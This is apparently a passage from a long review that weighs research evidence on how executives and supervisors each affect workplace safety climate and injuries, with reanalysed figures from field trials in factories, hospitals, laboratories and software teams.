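Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, tested a chain of influence from chief executives to frontline injuries in 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. The organizations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector (Tucker and Germain, 2017, *New Research*). For most links in the chain, people described the level above their own.

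| Link | Who answered | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's ethical leadership → chief executive's commitment to safety | 229 members of top management teams | Positive |
| Chief executive's commitment → top management's commitment | Top-team members, then 1,398 supervisors | Positive |
| Top management's commitment → supervisors' support for safety | Supervisors, then 2,714 frontline employees | Positive |
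| Supervisors' support → employees' injuries | The same frontline employees | Negative |

Tucker's report gives the direction of these links but not their size. Using different respondents avoids same-respondent bias in the middle of the chain. The last link is still open to that bias because the same employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries. The data come from a single point in time for each organization, so they can't show that the chief executive's priorities came first. For example, a chief executive may seem committed to safety because the organization already had good managers.

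Tucker also gives correlations for an overlapping set of 65 organizations. Senior managers rated the chief executive. Employees rated top management and supervisors, and also reported lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work.

| Correlation across organizations | Top management's commitment | Supervisors' commitment | Lost-time injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's commitment | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.33 |
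| Top management's commitment | | 0.82 | −0.54 |
| Supervisors' commitment | | | −0.47 |

If chief executives influence injuries only through the rest of top management, their commitment should correlate with injuries at 0.63 × −0.54 ≈ −0.34, which is almost exactly the observed figure. This fits Tucker and Germain's description of chief executives as directly influencing mainly the senior managers around them.

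But the figures do not suggest that top management's influence on injuries runs only through supervisors:

top management, at equal supervisor commitment = (−0.54 + 0.82 × 0.47) ÷ (1 − 0.82²) ≈ −0.47

supervisors, at equal top-management commitment = (−0.47 + 0.82 × 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.82²) ≈ −0.08

Top management accounted for almost all of the association with lost-time injuries in these organizations, as we would expect if executives control the hazards that cause serious injuries. In the 36 plants, supervisors accounted for almost all of the association with behaviour.

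This evidence is only suggestive. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.4, because organizations that scored well on one measure nearly always scored well on the other. Averaging supervisors' scores across a whole organization also removes the differences between supervisors, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. The pattern does not extend to minor injuries, which Tucker found were not significantly related to either executives' or supervisors' commitment across 102 organizations.

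Thirty-one organizations took part two years in a row, so Tucker could compare their first-year scores with lost-time injuries in the second year. Second-year injuries correlated most strongly with whether senior managers' performance reviews covered safety (−0.42), and less strongly with the commitment of chief executives (−0.35), top management (−0.33) and supervisors (−0.24). With so few organizations, this order could be due to chance, and Tucker did not adjust for first-year injuries.

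In the 54 organizations, top management supported safety strongly even under chief executives with low ethical leadership, as long as senior managers' reviews covered safety. A company rule that reviews must cover safety may therefore also partly replace a committed chief executive. Of 46 chief executives whom Tucker surveyed in 2013 and 2014, 64% said they considered safety when reviewing their senior managers and 24% said they did not.

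### Why an indirect effect supports both sides

In Tucker and colleagues' study, the chain of influence starts with the chief executive and reaches injuries through supervisors' support. The study is compatible with both the view that executives matter most and the view that supervisors do, because starting a change and carrying it out are different jobs.

How much each side can achieve also depends on how many people it reaches. In the 36 plants, executives who scored one standard deviation higher went with about 2.6 percentage points more safe behaviour. The corresponding figure for a supervisor, at equal organization-level climate, is 0.36 × 12.9 ≈ 4.6 points. But the supervisor affects one group, while the executives affect all eleven groups in an average plant:

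better executives = 11 × 2.6 ≈ 29 points, summed over the groups

one better supervisor = 4.6 points

eleven better supervisors = 11 × 4.6 ≈ 51 points

If these associations are causal, improving the executives would do about six times as much for behaviour as improving one supervisor, but only a little over half as much as improving all eleven supervisors. The executives may be the only people who can improve all eleven, since they control training budgets and promotions. This calculation also leaves out what the executives do about hazards.

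OHS Insider, a trade publication, concludes that executives' own conduct has to match and sustain what supervisors learn in safety training. That is plausible, but Tucker and colleagues did not study training, so their results can't confirm it.

### Chief executives and company injury rates

The broadest recent survey of this research is Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), which the research institute RAND Europe prepared to inform a planned international standard. RAND Europe screened 1,061 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and included 80. In those 80 studies, senior managers' activities, such as setting safety objectives, visiting sites and monitoring performance, were consistently associated with lower injury rates and a stronger safety culture.

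Few of the 80 studies can establish cause. Only one was a randomized trial. Another 36 were large or multi-site studies, 27 were small or single-site studies, 10 were mainly descriptive and 6 were literature reviews. The researchers graded the studies by design and did not fully appraise how well each was carried out.

The assessment also doesn't compare executives with supervisors. Members of the group drafting the standard had discussed the need to clarify how the role of top managers differs from that of middle managers and supervisors, but the researchers limited the review to top managers and excluded 20 studies because they focused on other leaders, such as supervisors. So the 80 studies that associate executives with better safety don't show whether supervisors matter more or less.

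Some recent studies compare chief executives using their companies' injury records, which avoids relying on workers' opinions. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) examines "generalist" chief executives, whose general management skills transfer between companies. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, companies led by generalists had injury and illness rates 12.7% lower than those led by specialists. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to more prudent hiring, lighter workloads and better information, and found it was larger in companies that faced intense competition or had trouble raising money.

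Michel Magnan and two co-authors studied more than 500 chief executives of large US companies between 2002 and 2011. Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces* reports that executives who had lived through a natural disaster between the ages of five and 15 ran companies with almost 24% fewer injuries. A company's injury rate can't have caused a natural disaster in its chief executive's childhood, which rules out one kind of reverse causation. The difference could still arise if boards that already cared about safety preferred a certain kind of chief executive.

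The estimate also depends on relatively few people. The researchers explain in Claims Journal that they counted only chief executives in the top tenth for disaster damage, which would be roughly 50 of the 500. These executives' companies were more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease excessive workloads, both largely executive decisions. The association with injuries was stronger where the chief executive had more power relative to the board.

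However, the link between a chief executive's power and safety depends on the source of that power. In a 2022 study by Haga of 31,924 observations of US workplaces, as summarized by Lloyd's Register Foundation, companies had fewer injuries when the chief executive's power came from formal position, but more when the chief executive was a founder or owner. Where formal power was high, injury rates also differed less between workplaces near headquarters and those in other states, which suggests that a chief executive's influence can reach distant sites.

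Haga also found fewer recorded injuries at companies that tied the chief executive's pay to injury counts. The lower counts may not mean the work was safer, because such bonuses can encourage companies to leave injuries unreported, according to another study in the assessment.

The percentages for particular traits also call for caution. The assessment includes studies that link fewer injuries to a cautious, "prevention-focused" outlook and fewer safety failures to perceived greed. When researchers test many traits, some will correlate with injury records by chance. Haga and Magnan also used US data from the same years, so their studies are not fully independent.

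None of these results show how much of an executive's influence bypasses supervisors. When a chief executive reduces workloads, workers may have fewer accidents because they are less tired, or because their supervisors have less reason to waive safety rules. The company's injury records would look the same in either case.

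## Field experiments on supervisors and on executives

Researchers can't tell from surveys and injury records whether good managers created a good climate or just worked where one already existed. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing how one level of management behaves while the other stays the same.

Randomly assigning supervisors to get help or not should spread those with a capable boss or an easy product about evenly across the two groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the help is probably the reason. Workers may still flatter their supervisor on a questionnaire, but they should do so equally in both groups, unless the experiment itself makes workers in one group more generous.

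### Two conversations per supervisor

Zohar and Polachek ran a randomized trial at a midsize company that builds steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. The company had 364 manufacturing workers in 26 teams. They used a random number generator to assign 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none.

Students phoned seven to nine workers in every team at random moments of the working day. They asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high). Each supervisor in the half that received feedback then spent 30 to 45 minutes with a graduate student, who showed him a chart of his team's answers and the average for the other supervisors receiving feedback. He chose a target for each of the three priorities. The graduate students had about an hour's training and gave no advice on how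 to reach the targets. Six weeks later they repeated the round. The scores stayed private, so no manager could reward or punish a supervisor for them.

Workers filled out questionnaires six to eight weeks before the 12-week programme and again six to eight weeks after it. The climate questions were the sixteen supervisor items used in the 36 plants. Two outside safety consultants, who did not know which half each team was in, audited every team at about the same times.

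| Measure | Feedback teams | Control teams | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety messages heard (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Speed messages heard (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Group-level climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Self-reported safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 | −0.29 |
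| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92 → 3.44 | 2.67 → 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 | +1.92 |

The last column subtracts the change in the control teams from the change in the feedback teams. For climate:

(3.93 − 3.32) − (3.29 − 3.19) = 0.61 − 0.10 = 0.51

This removes the effect of anything that influenced both halves equally, such as a quiet season. An effect of 0.51 is large for two short conversations. For comparison, the standard deviation among groups with the same executives in the 36 plants was 0.60 on the same scale.

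Workers began hearing more safety messages even sooner than the table suggests. The second round of phone calls came before the second feedback session, so the increase followed a single session.

The audit scores are the most convincing result, because the auditors had no stake in how any supervisor scored and did not know who had received feedback. The researchers removed from the checklist hazards that depended on senior management. The remaining items still included fire and electrical risks and handheld equipment, so supervisors evidently have some control over physical hazards as well as behaviour.

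### How well the result holds up

With only 26 teams, chance could still have affected the results. If a team's first climate score did not predict its second, the 0.51 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. First scores usually have some predictive value, so the real margin is probably smaller. The same rough calculation gives a similar margin for self-reported behaviour, where the effect was only 0.21. That effect is also significant in Zohar and Polachek's own model, but it is much less certain than the effect on climate.

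Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The model's coefficient for climate is 1.01, about twice the 0.51 that follows from the averages, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They also report average scores for teamwork messages as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1. The plain averages for the other measures are probably more reliable.

One supervisor randomly chosen to receive feedback declined because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it with a randomly chosen control team. He may have put less effort into safety because he was leaving, which would make the control group look worse. But his team was one of thirteen in that group, so even if its climate score had risen a full point less than another team's would have, the control average would have been only 0.08 lower.

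The control teams also reported safer behaviour, by 0.18 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the sessions with an improvement of 0.39 points instead of 0.21. The control workers had answered the same phone calls and worked alongside the feedback teams. If part of the treatment spread to them this way, subtracting their improvement removes some of the real effect, and 0.21 is too low. If something else in the company made everyone more careful, 0.21 is about right.

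Nobody knows how long the improvement lasted, because Zohar and Polachek cancelled their one-year follow-up survey when the company changed owners. From casual conversations, they got the impression that it had lasted for at least some participants. The trial was also limited to a single company, where supervisors may have been unusually willing to change.

### Supportive executives, and the case that remains untested

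The manufacturing manager, a member of the senior management team and the direct boss of all 26 supervisors, called the meeting that launched the project. The organizers presented it as a management-backed effort to close the gap between the company's safety policy and shop-floor practice. Supervisors from both halves attended, so the launch alone can't explain why the halves diverged. But it may have been necessary for the feedback to work, because a supervisor who knows that his boss wants more attention to safety takes little risk by acting on the chart.

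The trial estimates the effect of better supervision at only one level of executive commitment, presumably a fairly high one. Under hostile executives, the same feedback would achieve less if executives and supervisors amplify each other's influence, and more if good supervision compensates for weak executive commitment. The questionnaires covered supervisors but not top management, so the data don't show how committed workers thought their executives were, or whether that opinion changed.

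Hostile executives might also have ended the project. Workers in the feedback teams heard much less about speed, and their workload fell. Zohar and Polachek do not report what happened to output. The trial is good evidence that supervisors can improve safety climate when the people above them want it improved, but it doesn't show what supervisors can do when executives mainly want production.

### Earlier experiments with supervisors

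In the 2002 intervention study, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often their conversations with workers concerned safety. The share rose from 9% to 58% in 18 groups at a metal-processing plant. Minor injuries fell, and earplug use and safety climate improved, while 18 control groups changed little. The injury result is valuable because later trials mostly measured behaviour or opinions. But section managers also used the feedback to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority. The improvement therefore came from changes at two levels of management, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

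In *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, Zohar and Luria (2003) added a third level of management. Supervisors at three plants received feedback every two weeks for three months. Section managers told each supervisor how he compared with the others, expressed approval or disapproval, and set goals with him. Senior managers received summaries showing that workers behaved more safely as supervisors talked more about safety.

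| Site | Conversations about safety, start → end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour, start → later level |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining | 35% → 70% | 20% → near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% → 65% | 30% → near zero |
| Baked goods | 54% → 68% | 16% → near zero |
| Milk products | 15% → nearly 50% | higher → nearly 30% |

Zohar and Luria describe no control groups at these plants. They point to strong week-to-week correlations (−0.57 to −0.91) between supervisors' conversations and unsafe behaviour. However, any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. Observers also visited each group twice a week, which may have made workers more careful. The baked-goods plant had a new majority owner that was already pressing for better safety.

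At the refinery and the milk plant, supervisors talked about safety even more in the four months after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria infer that the supervisors' managers had started to treat safety as part of a supervisor's job. If so, the lasting change depended on those managers.

At the end of follow-up, the milk plant still had the least talk about safety and the most unsafe behaviour of the three plants. Its management put less punitive pressure on supervisors than management at the other plants, which would fit the idea that supervisors need pressure from above. But supervisors there also had little or no safety training, and they had to improve quality at the same time as part of the project. Workers were also slowest to stop jamming doors open, which let them avoid getting off a forklift or letting go of a cart at every doorway. Attention from supervisors seems to have less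 effect where the safe option takes workers more time.

In a trial published in 2010, Kines and colleagues tried the method on Danish building sites, where workers move around and the site keeps changing. According to EU-OSHA's *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*, four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, while three others served as controls and knew only that researchers were studying their conversations. At the start, workers recalled safety coming up in 6 to 16% of exchanges. That rate rose about sevenfold in one of the two coached groups. The share of site conditions and behaviour that met safety requirements rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other, but showed no significant trend among the controls.

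The researchers made over 22,000 observations, but these came from only five work gangs, so one unusual foreman could have changed the result a lot. Safety climate improved in only one coached group and on only one of seven dimensions. In Zohar and Polachek's trial, workers heard less about speed, but EU-OSHA reports that the foremen here talked more about safety without talking less about production or quality. More attention to safety may therefore not require less attention to output, although how much foremen talk about output doesn't show how much their gangs produce.

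These methods also depend on supervisors noticing what workers do. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* (2008) identifies workers' visibility as an important influence on how well supervisor-based programmes work. It describes a loop in which supervisors' attention leads workers to behave more safely, which encourages supervisors to keep paying attention.

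### What pooled studies of training add

Recent meta-analyses cover far more studies but mix leadership training with other kinds. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) combined 100 samples from programmes that included lectures, simulations and leadership training. Average improvements ranged from 0.25 standard deviations for voluntary safety efforts to 0.87 for safety knowledge. But 59 of the samples had no control group, and the control teams in Zohar and Polachek's trial show how much behaviour can improve without the treatment. The analysis excluded accidents and injuries because only three studies reported them.

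Training also improves learning more than it improves safety outcomes. In *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety*, Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) found average effects of 1.18 standard deviations on learning, 0.61 on transfer (using the training on the job) and 0.26 on indicators of safety itself. Across the 157 studies they reviewed, training seemed generally to have weaker effects when it aimed to protect people outside the organization rather than its own employees. Neither summary gives a separate figure for training supervisors or executives.

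In 2009, Mullen and Kelloway tested a one-day course for leaders in Canadian health care, described in Schwatka et al. (2019). Compared with a control group, the leaders who took it became more confident about promoting safety and more inclined to do so. In *Individualized behavior-based safety-leadership training*, Grill, Ulfdotter Samuelsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned Swedish construction site managers, who are one level above foremen, to training or no training. Trained managers improved by 0.64 to 0.99 standard deviations on several measures of feedback, listening and leadership, while the controls showed no significant change.

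That result is less reliable than one would expect from a randomized trial. Grill and colleagues assigned 68 managers but report results for only 35, and managers who found the training useful may have been more likely to stay. They also tested each group's change separately. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other can differ by chance alone, so the direct test is whether the trained managers improved more than the controls. They report outcomes for how managers lead, not for safety climate or injuries.

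### Executives who visited hospital wards

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) provides the main randomized evidence on executives. (This is Anita Tucker, not the Tucker who studied chief executives in Saskatchewan.) Management by walking around means that senior managers regularly visit work areas to watch the work and ask staff what gets in the way. Many American and British hospitals had adopted it to improve patient safety.

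Earlier evidence was mixed and partly selective. Seven hospitals had started one such programme, but only two kept it up for three years, and the published improvement in safety climate came from those two. At another hospital, climate worsened in two units that had the visits and improved or held steady in two that did not.

Tucker and Singer randomly chose 92 US hospitals for a safety survey, then randomly chose 24 of them to run an 18-month programme. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in the same area. Executives also held an open meeting with its staff about safety. Managers and selected staff then met to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible. This cycle took about three months, and hospitals completed one cycle in an average of four areas.

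The outcome was nurses' opinion, on a scale from 1 to 5, of whether quality and safety were improving. Hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. The average score fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in 56 areas with the programme and stayed at 3.8 in 138 comparable areas at control hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size and starting score, Tucker and Singer estimated an effect of −0.17 (standard error 0.08).

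The true effect could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.33. This is fairly good evidence that the average programme did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The analysis also leaves out 20 control hospitals that skipped the second survey and four programme hospitals that did not complete enough of the programme, two of them after heavy turnover among senior managers. Only 39% of the staff who received the second survey answered it.

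### When the visits helped and when they harmed

Results varied widely between areas. One ward that improved had a medication room too small for two nurses to work in at once. Executives saw the problem for themselves, discussed it with staff and moved the room. In an emergency department that got worse, the manager spent an entire safety meeting having staff score the importance of problems, and the department solved none of them. A safety officer at another hospital said it "becomes a bone of contention" if staff become more aware of problems and then see no solutions.

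Tucker and Singer found that areas improved more when a larger share of the solved problems were easy and when a senior manager was responsible for more of the problems. Solving more of the most serious problems made no clear difference.

Tucker and Singer overstate these effects. They write that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of easy problems, or 27 percentage points, was associated with one point more improvement. But their coefficient of 1.00 is the difference in improvement between an area where none of the solved problems were easy and one where all of them were. An increase of 27 percentage points would be associated with 0.27 × 1.00 = 0.27 points more improvement. For the share of problems assigned to senior managers, the corresponding figure is 0.23 × 0.79 ≈ 0.18, not 0.79.

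Neither condition was randomly assigned. Areas that already worked well may have found it easier to fix problems and to get an executive's attention. The finding about easy problems also comes from just 24 areas in eight hospitals, the only ones that scored their problems.

Tucker and Singer suspect that visits did harm when executives asked for concerns and then failed to act on them. The interviews support this, but the quantitative results only partly do. On average, areas identified 19 problems and acted on 11. If acting on problems mattered, areas that dealt with a larger share of them should have improved more, but the estimated effect was small and very uncertain (0.12, with a standard error of 0.33). At equal levels of problem-solving, areas with more visits had slightly worse results, though this could also be chance, so an executive's presence on the ward apparently did not help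 in itself.

### The comparison that no trial has made

Feedback to supervisors improved climate, while visits by executives left nurses slightly less satisfied with progress. At face value, these results favour supervisors, but the two approaches differed in almost every other way. The supervisor trials changed workers' daily conversations, whereas an average hospital area received only about three executive visits in 18 months. Factory workers rated their own supervisor's commitment to safety, while nurses rated whether their workplace was getting better, and a visit that drew attention to problems could lower that rating.

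The hospital trial also tested only a small part of what executives do. It randomly assigned some executives to visit staff, but did not randomize whether they hired more nurses, relaxed a schedule or promoted people for working safely. The disappointing result for visits is therefore weak evidence about the effects of budgets and promotions.

Experiments on executives are also harder to run because each company has only one top management team. Zohar and Polachek divided 26 supervisors at one manufacturer into two groups, but an experiment on 26 top management teams would need 26 companies. Tucker and Singer write that they would have struggled with more than 24 hospitals.

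Some researchers have intervened at several levels of an organization at once. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, combined activities at different levels of health-care organizations and found that climate and behaviour improved. This approach may suit an organization that just wants better safety, but it can't show which level's activities caused the improvement.

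None of these trials varied executives and supervisors separately in the same companies. Researchers could do this by randomly choosing which companies add safety to their senior managers' performance reviews and then, within every company, which supervisors receive feedback. Some groups would get both changes, some only one, and some neither. By measuring climate and injuries the same way in every group, researchers could estimate the effect of each level and whether the two amplify or compensate for each other.

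Even that trial would not cover hostile executives, since no company will agree to have its executives care less about safety. It would be more practical to repeat Zohar and Polachek's trial in companies where staff already rate top management very differently. The companies would differ in other ways too, but each trial would give a randomized estimate of what supervisors can achieve there. If the gain of 0.51 shrank towards zero where staff rated executives poorly, supervisors would probably need executives' support to change the safety climate.

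## Whether the findings hold for research teams

Most of the evidence on executives and supervisors comes from factories, construction and trucking. Workers at the invented plant repeat similar tasks, answer to one supervisor and may lose a finger if something goes wrong. A researcher may do a task only once, understand it better than their supervisor does, and make a mistake that harms strangers years later. Some of these differences increase the influence of executives relative to supervisors, and others reduce it.

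### Harm to workers and harm to other people

Worker safety means protecting the people who do the work, while product safety means protecting the people who use the product. A bicycle brake factory could have good guards on every machine and still ship untested brakes. Process safety means preventing accidents in the operation itself, such as a refinery explosion that could kill both workers and neighbours.

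When harm falls on outsiders, staff have less reason to be careful for their own sake, so their behavior probably depends more on what managers reward. Supervisors also have one less reason to be stricter than company policy, because the extra care no longer protects their own group. Lawsuits and lost customers are mainly the executives' problem. Executives therefore probably have more influence, relative to supervisors, than they do when staff themselves are at risk.

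Hospitals offer the best test, because patient safety concerns people other than the workers and researchers have measured both levels there. For *Healthcare climate* (2007), Zohar, Livne and colleagues asked 955 nurses in 69 units at three hospitals about both the hospital and their own unit. Six months later, they observed safety practices in each unit at five random times. Hospital climate and unit climate predicted safe handling of medication about equally well (Z = 2.65 and 2.93), and the results for emergency care were similar. The organization may therefore play a larger separate role in hospitals than in the 36 plants, where top management's score added almost nothing to the prediction when supervisor scores were equal.

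The two climates also interacted. Practices were safest where both were good and least safe where both were poor. A good unit climate could make up for a poor hospital climate, much as one level compensated for the other among truck drivers. But three hospitals are too few to compare executives, and much of the variation in hospital climate probably came from units that saw the same executives differently.

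*The Missing Link* (Lyon, 2007) studied 59 hospitals in one US non-profit system. Hospitals whose units differed more in safety climate complied less with procedures for treating heart attack patients. These differences may therefore matter for outsiders as well as staff, perhaps because a patient passes through several units and the weakest one can undo the work of the others.

It is less clear whether a company that protects its workers also protects everyone else. *Associations between patient safety culture and workplace safety culture in hospital settings* (Hesgrove, Zebrak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,684 staff at 28 US hospitals. Hospitals whose management scored well on support for workplace safety nearly always scored well on support for patient safety too (a standardized coefficient of 0.93). The same people answered similar questions about both in one survey, which inflates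 the figure. Hospitals are also a favourable place to find such a link, because a missing lifting aid can injure both nurse and patient.

*Do Occupational and Patient Safety Culture in Hospitals Share Predictors*, a study of 381 physicians and 567 nurses at two German university hospitals, found that worker and patient safety culture had mostly different predictors. Patient safety culture was associated with support from management (0.24), support from supervisors (0.18) and staffing (0.21). Worker safety culture was associated mainly with job satisfaction, burnout and conflict between work and private life. The researchers built a separate model for each, so their choice of predictors may explain part of the difference. Still, a good worker-safety score is weak evidence about product safety, especially where worker and product hazards have little in common, as at the brake factory.

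### Work that written procedures don't cover

Zohar and Luria found that groups followed company policy less closely where work was less formalized. It is hard to write procedures for research, so research supervisors probably have more discretion than factory supervisors, and more influence relative to executives.

University laboratories are the closest example. The principal investigator, the academic who heads a research group, acts as its supervisor and often greatly influences junior members' careers. According to the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), units within chemistry departments can be fairly autonomous.

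The University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their laboratories. Those whose principal investigator was actively engaged in safety reported fewer accidents and more use of lab coats and eye protection, according to Phys.org's *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). Imke Schroeder, one of the researchers, called the relationship with accidents very strong but not necessarily causal. Someone who has just had an accident may well judge their principal investigator more harshly. The survey also did not compare principal investigators with university leaders.

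Principal investigators would probably describe safety more favorably than others in their groups. In a survey of European universities, *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part II* found that people in supervisory positions rated laboratory safety and management's commitment higher than others did. Perceptions of safety also depended strongly on management's commitment, so the people above a research group still seem to matter even when the group is autonomous.

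*A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* cites a survey by Schröder and colleagues of 991 people in university laboratories, 133 in government and 120 in industry. University researchers wore protective equipment less often than the others. If the work was similar, the gap also suggests that organizations can influence research groups, for instance by enforcing common rules. But university researchers may be younger, less experienced or exposed to smaller hazards.

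*I Was Given Three Marks and Told to Buy a Porsche*, an interview study of academic supervisors, examined psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or admit mistakes. The time, resources and support that supervisors got from their university appeared to affect how well they could provide psychological safety in their own units. This fits the first link in Zohar and Luria's chain, from the organization to the supervisor, but the study concerns well-being, and the supervisors themselves described both the university's support and its effect on them.

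### Staff who judge for themselves

Experts can often assess a risk without asking anyone, so they should rely less on both senior executives and frontline supervisors. *Understanding nurses' and physicians' fear of repercussions for reporting errors* (Castel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2015) allows a rough test of this because it analyses physicians and nurses separately. The survey covered 2,319 nurses and 386 physicians at ten Canadian health care organizations. Higher outcome scores mean less fear of reporting errors.

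| Change in outcome per extra point of leadership support | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Organization leaders, before adding unit leaders to the model | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| Organization leaders, at equal support from unit leaders | 0.095 | 0.201 |
| Unit leaders, at equal support from organization leaders | 0.221 | 0.259 |

Castel and colleagues stress that organization leaders explained far more of the variance than unit leaders did (11.3% against 4.5% for nurses, and 23% against 4.6% for physicians). But they entered the score for organization leaders into the model first, which assigns to it all the variance that the two scores jointly explain. In the final model, the score for unit leaders had the larger coefficient in both professions.

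Adding unit leaders to the model reduced the organization's coefficient by 58% for nurses and 43% for physicians. If unit leaders convey the organization's priorities, these percentages estimate how much of its influence passes through them. The comparable figure in the 36 plants was about 75%. The lower figure for physicians makes sense because they have little close supervision, but the unit scale was also less reliable for them, which would make the share look smaller than it is.

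Support from the two levels of leaders together explained about 28% of the variance in fear of reporting among physicians and 16% among nurses, which contradicts, in this survey, the prediction that experts care less about any boss. But fear of reporting is largely fear of how bosses will react, so physicians might respond to leaders on this question and still ignore them on clinical ones. Fewer than a third of the nurses and a quarter of the physicians answered the survey.

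Studies of software developers suggest that climate influences experts partly by changing their attitudes. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) used a 2020 survey of 156 US developers about privacy, which protects users rather than staff. The survey adapted a safety climate questionnaire, with items such as "Management is sincere in its efforts to ensure end-users data privacy". Developers who saw a better privacy climate had more favourable attitudes to privacy (coefficient 0.414), and those with more favourable attitudes reported more privacy practices (0.353). The indirect effect of climate on reported practices, through attitudes, was therefore about 0.15 (0.414 × 0.353), compared with a direct effect of 0.02.

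The estimate of climate's direct effect on practices may be too low. The two correlated at 0.40, but the model controlled for how important developers considered the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One item on that scale was "Since the GDPR, privacy issues are more frequently discussed at my work", which describes the workplace as much as the law, so controlling for the scale could remove some of climate's own effect. About 40% of the respondents headed a development team or organization, so many of them were rating management that included themselves.

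*The Importance of Security Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Arizon-Peretz, Hadar and Luria, 2022) surveyed 499 developers in seven countries at one information technology company. Developers who saw a better security climate took more initiative on security, partly because they were more confident that they could handle it. The link between climate and confidence was weaker in individualist cultures, as we would expect if people who prefer to decide for themselves respond less to their organization. But seven countries is a small sample for comparing cultures.

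Experts may also want to work safely but not know how. Ayalon and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues in which 30 professional developers wrote code that had to comply with the GDPR. Most of their solutions did not comply, even with explicit reminders and access to a privacy expert. Executives and supervisors could not have fixed that just by giving privacy a higher priority.

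### Several bosses and shifting teams

A researcher may have a line manager who writes the performance review, a project lead who sets the deadlines, and a different project lead next quarter. Each has less influence than a factory supervisor, and members of a team that lasts three months have little time to form a shared view of any of them. The executives stay the same from one project to the next and can settle disputes between bosses. Executives should therefore have more influence relative to supervisors when teams change often. Castel and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the organization's larger effect on physicians, who may work in several units of one organization. They did not, however, compare physicians who worked in one unit with those who worked in several.

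Developers do report conflicting signals. *Understanding developers’ privacy and security mindsets via climate theory* (2021), based on interviews with 27 practitioners at 14 companies, found that management and others at work gave them inconsistent cues about privacy and security, and that many of the cues implied a low priority. *DASP* (2022), a study of why developers adopt security practices, found that engineers were frustrated when management and other departments did not treat security as important, because this made it hard to put security ahead of other tasks. If a team lead wants secure code and a product department wants a feature by Friday, the feature may therefore come first unless someone senior to both sets the priority.

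Middle managers may also matter more than a survey that covers only two levels of management can show. In *Patient safety culture in Austria and recommendations of evidence-based instruments*, hospital staff's overall grade for patient safety correlated at 0.53 with support from their supervisor, 0.65 with support from unit management and 0.64 with support from hospital management. The grades and the ratings of support are opinions from a single survey, and the three kinds of support probably overlap a good deal.

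### Colleagues as a source of norms

Researchers often learn how to work from the colleagues around them. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* describes climate as arising from contact among members as well as between members and their leader. For *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), Iwaya and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in nine countries. According to Ayalon and colleagues' summary, the study identified both leadership support and team norms as important for privacy work.

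When colleagues strongly influence one another, executives and supervisors probably have less influence. Colleagues' influence can also be mistaken for the supervisor's. If two research groups differ because one has a careful senior engineer whom everyone copies, researchers who survey the groups may attribute the difference to the supervisors.

*Acute care nurses' perceptions of leadership, teamwork, turnover intention and patient safety* (Zaheer, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2021) covers 183 nurses and other non-physician staff in four units of one Canadian hospital. Staff who saw more support from senior leaders and better teamwork gave their unit a higher patient safety grade. Supervisors' support made no significant difference to the grade, and it did not change how strongly senior leaders' support was linked to the grade.

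The published correlations show why the supervisor's effect disappeared. Supervisor support correlated at 0.47 with the safety grade, 0.49 with senior leaders' support and 0.59 with teamwork. Holding only senior leaders' support constant leaves a standardized effect of

(0.469 − 0.490 × 0.574) ÷ (1 − 0.490²) ≈ 0.25

for supervisors. Adding teamwork reduces it to about 0.06. Supervisors may improve safety by getting people to work together, in which case the effect is real but passes through colleagues. Or staff in a friendly unit may simply think well of everyone in it. Zaheer and colleagues also measured supervisors with only two items, while the nurses they interviewed cared about other things, such as getting feedback after an error.

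*Determinants of safety climate at primary care level* covered 138 health facilities in Ghana, Malawi and Uganda and found that teamwork and supportive supervision best accounted for safety climate. So supervisors can still contribute to safety climate when colleagues work well together.

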